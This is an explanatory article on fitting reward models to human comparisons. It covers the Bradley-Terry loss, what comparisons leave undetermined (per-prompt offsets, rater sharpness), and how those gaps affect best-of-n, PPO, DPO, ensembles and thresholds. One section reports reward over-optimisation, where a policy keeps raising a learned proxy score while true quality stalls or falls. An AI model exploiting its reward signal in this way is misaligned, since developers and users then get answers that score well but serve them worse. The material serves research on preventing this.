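# Reward-model overfitting and what human comparisons can identify when raters disagree

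## How a reward model is fitted to human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, as an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of language models fit such networks because much of what they want from an answer, such as tact or the right amount of detail, has no formula. Ideal answers are also hard to collect in bulk. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. They fit the reward model to these choices so that it can score responses no rater has read, then use the scores to train or steer a language model. This procedure is usually called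 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the primary reference for the method. They had people choose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for language models. OpenAI first taught a model to follow instructions, then fitted a reward model to human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and finally used about 31,000 more prompts to train the instruction-following model to score higher on the reward model. ChatGPT was trained with the same methods, with small changes in data collection.

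### One comparison, from the rater to the network

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. Asked whether it knew who the South African president was, one model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

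The reward model is fitted to three items from each comparison: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the other response y_l. The stored choice is the same whether the rater cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller sentence. Some interfaces also let raters record how much better the preferred response is, but Lambert reports that most developers discard this rating and keep only the direction of the choice. Meta used the rating in Llama 2, adding a loss term that encouraged a larger difference in reward where the rater had seen a larger difference in quality. It dropped the term in Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

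To build the network that scores the two responses, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a "scalar head" that produces a single number. The network reads the prompt x and a response y together and summarizes them as a list of numbers, typically its internal state at the last token. In LLaMA 7B, this list has 4,096 numbers. The head multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results to get the reward r(x, y).

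A rule must now connect two rewards to one choice. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward gives the form that reward models use:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

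The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its input here is the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, which is the first response's reward minus the second's. With a gap of 0, the model predicts that raters choose the first response 50% of the time. With a gap of 1 it predicts 73%, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Each further unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the gap is the log-odds that raters choose the first response. The model makes the strong assumption that nothing except the gap affects raters' choices. Lambert defends this assumption only as an approximation that often works well.

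To fit the network, developers penalise it according to how improbable it made the choice that the rater actually recorded. The penalty, or loss, for one comparison is the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose that an untrained reward model gives "Jacob Zuma" 0.3 and the Ramaphosa response 0.1. The gap in favour of the preferred response is −0.2, the model puts the rater's choice at 45%, and the loss is 0.80. Calculus supplies the correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), here −0.55, so a small step downhill raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The step changes the weights of the head in proportion to the difference between the two internal summaries, and it passes back through the rest of the network in the usual way. How hard one comparison pulls depends on how wrong the model was about it:

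| Reward gap in favour of the rater's choice | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | Size of the pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The pull weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

The developer looks for the network settings that make all the recorded choices in the dataset, taken together, as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the task becomes minimising the average loss. For example, if a hundred raters compared the same two responses and 73 chose the first, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.99, where the predicted probability of choosing the first response is 73%.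 Preference datasets rarely hold a hundred labels for one pair, so the network has to pool evidence from pairs whose summaries look alike. Liu and colleagues show that, with the summaries held fixed, this fitting is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between them. Real reward models also adjust the summaries during training, so the textbook guarantees for logistic regression no longer apply directly.

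A rater who ranks several responses to a prompt supplies a comparison for every pair. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Most developers train on the data for only one pass to reduce the risk of overfitting.

### Choosing and training with the score

The simpler use of a fitted reward is best-of-n. A developer samples n responses to a prompt from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes the distribution of returned answers without changing the language model itself. Researchers measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability of a response under the new distribution and under the old. For best-of-n, the conventional formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so the shift grows much more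 slowly than the number of samples.

Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the model. The language model under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, the policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The policy π maximises

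E r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· given x) ‖ π_ref(· given x))

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of departure. The KL term likewise averages over prompts. This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The ideal policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

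Under that solution, the size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign. If two responses have a gap of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better one by about 7 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the true gap was 0.5, the second figure should have been about 150. Errors in the size of the gap don't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, inverts the same algebra to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. It puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the same statistical assumption about raters as fitting a reward model does.

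### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during policy training while quality by a better standard stalls or falls. It can also occur in best-of-n sampling as n grows. A fitted reward is a proxy whose scores are too high for some responses and too low for others, and searching for the highest score tends to select responses whose scores are too high.

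Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later declined, while the learned reward kept rising. The effect was weaker with more comparisons and larger reward models. In their set-up, a KL penalty behaved much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

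The effect of the amount of comparison data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) published a follow-up, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The square root of the logarithm grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase, and the best gold scores closely followed a curve of this shape, both for best-of-n and for an idealised version of KL-penalised training.

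The exact form of the curve is less certain than the fact that it is flat. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits about as well, but growth proportional to the amount of data, or to its square root, fits badly. A single gold model, rather than human raters, supplied every label in these experiments, so differences of taste between raters could not affect the results.

### Where learned rewards stand in 2026

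Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, and in some training runs they are not the main one. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the faster-moving part of the field, with RLHF now one component among several. Most set-ups for checkable tasks use no learned reward model. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty for these tasks, partly because the reward is harder to exploit than a learned one.

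Developers still use learned rewards where no automatic checker exists, as for tone, helpfulness and the quality of open-ended writing. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, ends with a stage that uses verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general polish. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million preference pairs, then briefly on roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. Lambert's account relies on open recipes like these because the companies behind the leading models have not published theirs in full.

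### Three sources of trouble

The South African comparison shows how the fit can go wrong. Adding ten to both scores does not change the predicted choice, so no number of comparisons could determine which pair of scores is right.

Having too few comparisons is a separate problem. The loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's, so a flexible network with few other comparisons to constrain it may predict a near-certain preference from one rater's choice. More data of the same kind would help.

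A hurried rater may press the wrong button. Two equally careful raters may also prefer different responses when a prompt has no correct answer. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a single probability to each pair of responses, so it doesn't separate mistakes from real differences in preference.

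## What comparisons leave undetermined

A developer can add a constant to every score for a prompt without changing how well the reward model fits, and can choose a different constant for each prompt. Let r be any reward function and C any function of the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

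Predicted probabilities depend only on this gap, so r and r′ give any set of recorded choices the same likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition and warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements.

The prompt offset C(x) might be +10 for the question about the South African president and −3 for a request for a poem. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices give no information about the difference between these offsets. A dataset with 33,000 prompts, about the size of InstructGPT's, leaves at least 33,000 such constants undetermined.

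Under ideal conditions, comparisons leave only one thing about the reward function undetermined, a constant C(x) added to the reward of every response to prompt x. Suppose that raters choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and that there are unlimited choices for every pair of responses to a prompt. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each choice probability p corresponds to exactly one reward gap, log(p/(1 − p)). Two reward functions that agree on every gap within a prompt can therefore differ only by C(x). The data determine which response to a prompt has the higher reward and by how much, but not how rewards compare across prompts. For example, a reward of 4 for a poem and 1 for a factual answer to a different prompt is no evidence that the poem is better.

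### Which items the comparisons connect

Statisticians worked out the same problem for fixed lists of items, such as the players in a chess league. The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two that someone has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that unlimited data determine all the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any item to any other. The analyst then fixes the constant by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero or setting one item's reward to zero.

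Four items show what goes wrong without a connection. Suppose raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, many times over. They choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, so A is 1 above B and C is 2 above D. Both of these sets of rewards fit perfectly:

| Rewards for A, B, C, D | A chosen over B | C chosen over D | A chosen over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2, 0 | 73% | 88% | 27% |
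| 6, 5, 2, 0 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The two fits make nearly opposite predictions about A and C. More comparisons within the two pairs would never determine the gap between A and C, but comparing B with C would. If raters split evenly on B and C, those two have equal rewards, and the other gaps follow by addition. A's reward is then 3 higher than D's, although nobody compared A with D.

With a finite set of recorded choices, the maximum-likelihood rewards are finite and unique, up to the common constant, if and only if the graph of wins is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from one item to another if the first has beaten the second at least once, and it is strongly connected if one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. The mathematician Lester Ford Jr. gave this condition in 1957. It is stricter than ordinary connectedness, which ignores the direction of the arrows. Equivalently,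 however one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat a member of the other. An item that has won all its comparisons violates the condition because no arrow leads to it, and its fitted reward goes to infinity. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition is the same whichever linear constraint the analyst uses to fix the constant.

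The Bradley-Terry model gives both items in a pair some chance of winning, so with enough comparisons, each item in every compared pair will have beaten the other at least once. A connected comparison graph is then also strongly connected.

Connection is also a matter of degree. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison adds one unit of conductance between two items. They bound the error in the estimated gap between two items by two terms, one that grows with the square root of the effective resistance between them and one that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. If raters compared A with B a hundred times, B with C once and C with D a hundred times, the resistances of the three links would be 0.01, 1 and 0.01. Resistances along a chain add up, so the resistance between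 A and D would be 1.02, and the resistance term would be about ten times as large for A and D as for A and B. The theorem concerns large numbers of items, so this four-item example only illustrates why a gap is poorly estimated when the two items are linked through a single comparison.

Preference data for language models is designed to compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant, which can be added to the scores of all its responses without changing the differences between them. If raters compared four responses to one prompt in two unconnected pairs, that prompt would have two free constants, one for each pair. InstructGPT avoided this by having raters rank all the responses they saw for a prompt.

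### The offset a neural network ends up with

The classical analysis estimates a separate score for each item. A reward model computes every score from one shared set of weights, so the fitted network has a definite score for every prompt and response, and therefore an offset for every prompt. The comparisons do not determine these offsets, which depend on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the path of training.

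The simplest case is a network whose internal summaries stay fixed while the developer trains only the scalar head. Suppose one number in the summary depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length, and so is the same for both responses. Training changes a weight in the head only if the number it multiplies differs between the two summaries, so the weight on prompt length keeps its arbitrary starting value. That value multiplied by the prompt's length becomes part of the offset. Liu and colleagues give the general rule that comparisons identify only those directions of the head's weights that change some reward gap.

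Shared weights can also make an offset look better supported than it is. Suppose a reward model's only feature is response length. One prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, another has responses of 400 and 500 words, and in both cases raters choose the longer response 73% of the time. A reward equal to the word count in hundreds fits exactly, giving 1 and 2 for the first prompt and 4 and 5 for the second. A reward that measures length relative to the prompt's average, also in hundreds of words, gives −0.5 and 0.5 for both prompts and fits just as well.

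The plain word count ranks both long responses above both short ones, while the relative count puts the two prompts level. The plain count's ranking across prompts rests entirely on the assumption that a word is worth the same on every prompt. A developer who tried only the plain count would get a very precise estimate of its weight, 1 per hundred words, and might think the ranking across prompts was equally secure. More comparisons within prompts would make that estimate more precise but would not test the assumption.

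Sharing weights also matters within prompts. When a pair has only one label, as most do, the gap between its two responses can't be estimated from how often raters prefer one to the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard reward models then learn the size of the gap entirely by generalising between comparisons.

### Reward scale and rater sharpness

Even unlimited labels on every pair would leave a second ambiguity, because the standard Bradley-Terry model says nothing explicit about how reliably raters choose the response with the higher reward. One can add this to the model with a sharpness b:

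P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(b · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

At b = 0, raters choose at random. As b grows, they choose the higher-reward response more consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls b the rationality coefficient and notes that the usual form of the model sets it to 1.

Doubling every reward and halving the sharpness b leaves every choice probability unchanged, because the data identify only b times the reward gap. If raters choose the first of two responses 73% of the time, the gap may be 1 with sharpness 1, 2 with sharpness 0.5, or 10 with sharpness 0.1. Setting b to 1 is a convention that defines the unit of reward as the gap at which these raters choose the better response 73% of the time. The unit therefore depends on the raters. A hurried panel with half the sharpness would choose the better of the same two responses only 62% of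 the time, and a reward model fitted to its choices would give them a gap of 0.5.

Estimating b itself, according to the survey, requires a calibration reward function, meaning some comparisons whose true gap is already known. Without one, we can still learn how sharp raters are relative to each other. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves this for raters who share the same underlying rewards and judge the same pair. If one rater chooses the first response 88% of the time and another 73%, their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first rater is twice as sharp. Their sharpness could be 2 and 1 with a gap of 1, or 1 and 0.5 with a gap of 2. In the paper's simulation, the researchers gave two raters sharpness 0.01 and 1, estimated both from their choices, and then, again by convention, rescaled the estimates so that the larger equalled 1.

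*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends the result to several experts whose comparisons overlap. Their comparisons identify the rewards up to a shift and a change of scale, with a matching change to all the experts' sharpness parameters. If the model allows negative sharpness, for experts who consistently choose the worse response, the sign of the rewards also needs an outside assumption, because reversing the sign of every reward and every sharpness parameter leaves all the probabilities unchanged. These results require a record of who made each choice, which anonymous binary labels lack.

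So far b has been constant for each rater. If it can differ freely from pair to pair, the data identify only which response in each pair has the higher reward, because any reward gap with the right sign can produce the observed probability given a suitable b for that pair.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also allows a default for each pair, a lean towards one response that has nothing to do with its reward. The log-odds of a choice are then the default plus sharpness times the reward gap. If sharpness is 1, raters who choose the longer response 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) may prefer it by a gap of 1 and have no default, or they may on reflection prefer the shorter one (a gap of −1) and have a default of 2 towards the longer one. The paper proves that every possible set of rewards fits the data for some choice of defaults. A larger network, a Bayesian prior or more labels of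 the same kind therefore cannot by itself recover the rewards.

The proof is easy because the model has one free default for each observed probability. Tying the defaults to a few measurable features, such as length or position on the screen, would restore some information. But the Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem only by assuming that every default is zero and that sharpness never varies, and comparisons alone cannot confirm these assumptions against such a flexible alternative.

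Judgements of single responses can supply the zero and unit that comparisons leave undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that gives each response an average quality and a spread, both of which comparisons only partly determine. To fix them, raters also judge whether a single response's quality exceeds a lower bar and whether it exceeds a higher one. If 84% of judgements put a response above the lower bar and 50% put it above the higher, and quality follows a bell curve as the model assumes, then the response's average is at the higher bar and its standard deviation is the distance between the two. The numbers assigned to the bars are still a convention, but they hold across all prompts if raters apply the bars consistently.

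### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each source of data, they group reward functions into classes whose members would all produce exactly the same data. Even unlimited data from that source reveal only which class contains the true reward function. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every function in the class leads to the same result. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly defines a preference model as identifiable if unlimited data would reveal a reward function that leads to behaviour equivalent to the true reward's, even if the two functions differ.

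Applied to language models, the test separates the two ambiguities. Best-of-n uses only the order of rewards within a prompt, so neither an offset nor a change of scale affects it. An offset doesn't affect the ideal KL-penalised policy either, because the factor e^(C(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A change of scale does affect this policy, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A developer who adjusts β until the outputs look right can therefore correct a uniform scale error without noticing it. But if raters were accurate on arithmetic and hurried on poetry, the scale error would differ between the two, and no single β would correct both.

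Skalse and colleagues proved their results in a broader setting, where an agent moves through a finite set of states and receives a reward for each step, or transition. The return of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They model a noisy rater by applying the Bradley-Terry model to returns, with a given sharpness b, and assume unlimited comparisons of every pair.

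If raters compare fragments of trajectories of any length, these assumptions determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0 by definition. The reward of the transition is (1/b) · log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the rater prefers it to the empty fragment. The empty fragment fixes the constant, and the known b fixes the scale. Raters of language-model responses have no empty option with a known reward, and nobody knows their b.

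The result is weaker if raters compare only full trajectories that begin in a starting state. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can assign any number to each state. Over a full trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, every return falls by k and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward except for this kind of shaping and arbitrary rewards for transitions the agent can never reach.

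That single k depends on raters comparing trajectories with different starting states. If the prompt is the starting state and the response is the trajectory, raters never compare responses to different prompts, so Φ(s₀) can differ between prompts. This is the prompt offset again, with C(x) = −Φ(x).

The paper also covers raters who make no errors and always choose the higher return:

| What raters compare | How they choose | What unlimited data leave free |
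|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Bradley-Terry noise, known b | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories | Bradley-Terry noise, known b | Shaping with one common k; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments of any length | Without error | Rewards of impossible transitions and the scale; in some environments, any change that preserves order and keeps zero at zero |
| Full trajectories | Without error | At least shaping with one common k, the scale and rewards of unreachable transitions |
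| Lotteries over full trajectories | Without error, by average return | Shaping with one common k, the scale and rewards of unreachable transitions |

Raters who err in the assumed way reveal more than raters who never err. A perfect rater always chooses the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices reveal only the order. A noisy rater errs less often as the gap between options grows, so the size of the gap can be estimated from the error rate. The size can matter for decisions. Suppose a safe action yields 1 and a gamble yields either 0 or a larger prize with equal chances. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is 3, since it is then worth 1.5 on average, but the worse choice if the prize is 1.5, since it is then worth 0.75. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that, in a fixed environment,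 noisy comparisons suffice for computing the best policy, while error-free comparisons of fragments sometimes do not.

They also stress that the favourable results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and acknowledge that real raters are unlikely to match it. Other curves that turn reward gaps into probabilities are just as traditional. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the bell curve's cumulative distribution in place of the logistic function. If raters choose the better response 73% of the time on one pair and 99.75% of the time on another, the second gap is six times the first under the logistic curve but about 4.6 times the first under Thurstone–Mosteller.

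## Where the free constant matters and how it is fixed

The prompt offset C(x) does not affect methods that only compare responses to the same prompt, which include the main ways of training a policy. It does affect results when a developer compares scores across prompts, combines reward models by certain rules, or applies a nonlinear function to the reward.

### Where the offset cancels

An offset changes neither the choice in best-of-n nor the ideal KL-penalised policy. Written out in full, that policy is

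π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y given x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response y. An offset multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with a reference probability of 50%, and β is 1. Rewards of 1 and −1 give them weights of 1.36 and 0.18, so Z(x) is 1.54 and the ideal policy chooses the first response 88% of the time. With rewards of 11 and 9, the weights and Z(x) are all about 22,000 times larger, and the answer is still 88%.

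Direct preference optimisation relies on this cancellation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms of the formula for the ideal policy and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. This avoids having to compute the term, which would require an impractical sum over every possible text.

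The first term alone is also a reward function, with a fixed offset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be put in this form by subtracting β · log Z(x). In the example above, subtracting 0.43 from rewards of 1 and −1 gives 0.57 and −1.43, as does subtracting 10.43 from rewards of 11 and 9. Under this convention, a response scores zero if training left its probability unchanged, so a score of zero is not evidence of how good the response is.

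Policy-gradient methods reach the policy in small steps, sampling responses and changing the probability of each in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect when averaged over all possible responses, because a policy cannot make every response more likely at once. But training steps use only a few samples, so the constant matters unless the baseline removes it. One solution is to sample a group of responses to the same prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each reward. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which concerns training coding agents, gives a short proof that this exactly removes any constant shared by the group. For example, rewards of 11, 10 and 9 become 1, 0 and −1, while rewards of 1, 0 and −1 stay the same.

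### What the value model has to learn in PPO

PPO usually learns its baseline with a value model V(x), which predicts the reward that the current policy will earn on prompt x. In the simplest version, PPO changes each response's probability according to its advantage, r(x, y) − V(x). Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that if the reward for a prompt rises by an offset, V(x) must rise by the same amount to leave the advantage unchanged. The value model therefore has to learn an arbitrary offset for each prompt as well as how well the policy is doing.

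Suppose the value model V(x) starts at 0. With rewards of 1 and −1, PPO makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. With rewards of 11 and 9, it pushes the probabilities of both up almost equally hard. The two runs agree only once V(x) has reached 10 in the second. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates for two equivalent reward functions when V has the same initial value.

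P3O, an alternative to PPO, samples two responses per prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so it needs no value model. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 chose P3O's responses over PPO's 57% of the time. This result doesn't show how much the offset harms PPO, because P3O also replaces PPO's token-by-token updates with updates for whole responses.

### The minimum of several reward models

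Some developers score each response with several reward models and keep the lowest score, so that an overly high score from one model cannot make a bad response look good. This only works if the models' scores have a common zero. In the table below, two models disagree about two responses to one prompt, and a developer then adds 10 to both of model A's scores.

| Score | First response | Second response | Higher score |
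|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | −1 | First |
| Model B | −0.5 | 0.5 | Second |
| Minimum of A and B | −0.5 | −1 | First |
| Mean of A and B | 0.25 | −0.25 | First |
| Model A plus 10 | 11 | 9 | First |
| Minimum after the change | −0.5 | 0.5 | Second |
| Mean after the change | 5.25 | 4.75 | First |

Adding 10 to model A's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but it reverses which response has the higher minimum score. Model A's scores are now so high that the minimum always comes from model B, so model A no longer affects the choice. Using the mean instead leaves the choice unchanged, because the models' offsets average into a single offset for the prompt.

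The median has the same weakness. If a third model scores the responses 0.4 and −0.4, the medians are 0.4 and −0.4, and the first response wins because two of the three models score it higher. Add 10 to model A's scores and subtract 10 from the third model's, and model B's score becomes the median for both responses, so the second response wins. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the minimum and median meaningless when models differ in their offsets. Subtracting the standard deviation across models from their mean is no safer, since with two models it gives exactly the minimum.

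### Thresholds and averages across prompts

Suppose a service shows a response only if its reward exceeds 1. Two prompts each have a response that scores 2. Subtracting 3 from every score for the second prompt leaves the model's fit to the comparisons unchanged, but the service now blocks that prompt's response.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct. It recommends an extra calibration layer for uses such as safety gating and routing (deciding which model should handle a request). If offsets vary between prompts, the same score could mean different things, so the layer would need to take the prompt into account as well as the score. Its designer would also need evidence about quality that comparisons within prompts do not contain.

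The average rewards of two policies can be compared if both answer the same prompts, because both averages then include the same average offset, which drops out of the difference. But if one policy averages 2.1 on coding prompts and 0.4 on poetry prompts, the difference may come entirely from the offsets. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about domains that raters never compare with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen comparisons, its calibration and its effect on the policy, rather than by its raw scores.

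### Passing the reward through a curve

Some developers transform the reward before training the policy on it, partly because raw Bradley-Terry rewards have no diminishing returns. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) imagine two responses that raters would prefer to a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by about 10, though people would hardly notice the difference and a learned reward probably can't detect it reliably.

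Taking the logarithm of the logistic function, log σ(r), flattens the reward at high values. But how much it flattens a given gap depends on the offset:

| Original rewards | After log σ | Gap after log σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | −0.31 and −1.31 | 1.00 |
| 11 and 9 | −0.00002 and −0.00012 | 0.0001 |
| −9 and −11 | −9.00 and −11.00 | 2.00 |

All three rows represent the same preference, with a gap of 2 before the transformation. In the second row, the policy has almost no incentive to favor the better response, while in the third the transformation has no effect. Wang and colleagues note that every nonlinear transformation is sensitive to the offset in this way.

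### Tasks whose length varies

In multi-step tasks, a free constant can reverse the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* considers raters who compare fragments of equal length by their total reward. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step changes the total for a fragment of n steps by cn. Both totals in a comparison change by the same amount, so the raters' choices stay the same.

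Adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the total for a complete attempt by c times its length, which matters if attempts can end at different times. Suppose an agent in a grid loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. A direct route of 3 steps totals −3 and a detour of 10 steps totals −10. Adding 2 to every step makes the totals 3 and 10, so the detour is now better than the direct route, and never reaching the goal is better still. Comparisons of two-step fragments cannot distinguish these two reward functions, because adding 2 per step raises every fragment's total by 4.

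If all attempts from a given state have the same length, the constant does no harm. The paper suggests this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to last a fixed number of steps. In its experiments on grid tasks that end at a goal, learning from total reward failed badly without a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences. Comparing fragments of different lengths would also determine the constant, which is why Skalse and colleagues could recover the reward from comparisons of fragments of any length.

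The paper proposes that raters instead choose by regret, meaning how far a fragment's decisions fall short of the best available. Changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step would make walking towards the goal a mistake, so it would change their choices. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons made this way identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. It also reports that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did in a simulated delivery task. The result depends on raters recognising good decisions, which is harder in areas they know little about.

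A language model's response usually receives one reward at the end, so it carries one offset however long it is. If a developer instead scored each turn of a conversation and added up the scores, the total for a longer conversation would include more offsets, and the problem would return.

### Centring each pair at zero

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the minimum and median of reward models fitted to comparisons, so they needed the models to agree on a zero. They add a small penalty to the loss for each comparison:

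η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

Here η is a small positive number. The paper gives the term a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sum away from zero, but the stated aim is to pull the sum towards zero.

Model A's scores of 11 and 9 sum to 20. Subtracting 10 from both makes the sum zero without changing the gap, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. Even a tiny η is therefore enough to produce this shift if the network is flexible enough to give each prompt its own offset. The scores return to 1 and −1, and taking the minimum selects the first response again.

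When raters compare every pair among three or more responses, the penalty shrinks the gaps between rewards as well as fixing the offset. For example, rewards of 2, 0 and −2 average zero, but the three pairs have sums of 2, 0 and −2, so the penalty still applies. It disappears completely only when all three rewards are zero.

To be combined, reward models only need to share a zero on each prompt, and that zero can mean a different quality on different prompts. The models share a zero on the training prompts if developers fit them all to the same pairs, but on new prompts the developer has to trust that the centring carries over. In best-of-n, it would be safer to subtract each model's average score over the candidates before taking the minimum across models, because this removes the offsets exactly.

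Centring does not make scores comparable across prompts. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores of a fixed list of items sum to zero, which removes one constant and keeps every difference between items. Centring each prompt's scores separately removes one constant per prompt, which also removes any real difference in quality between prompts.

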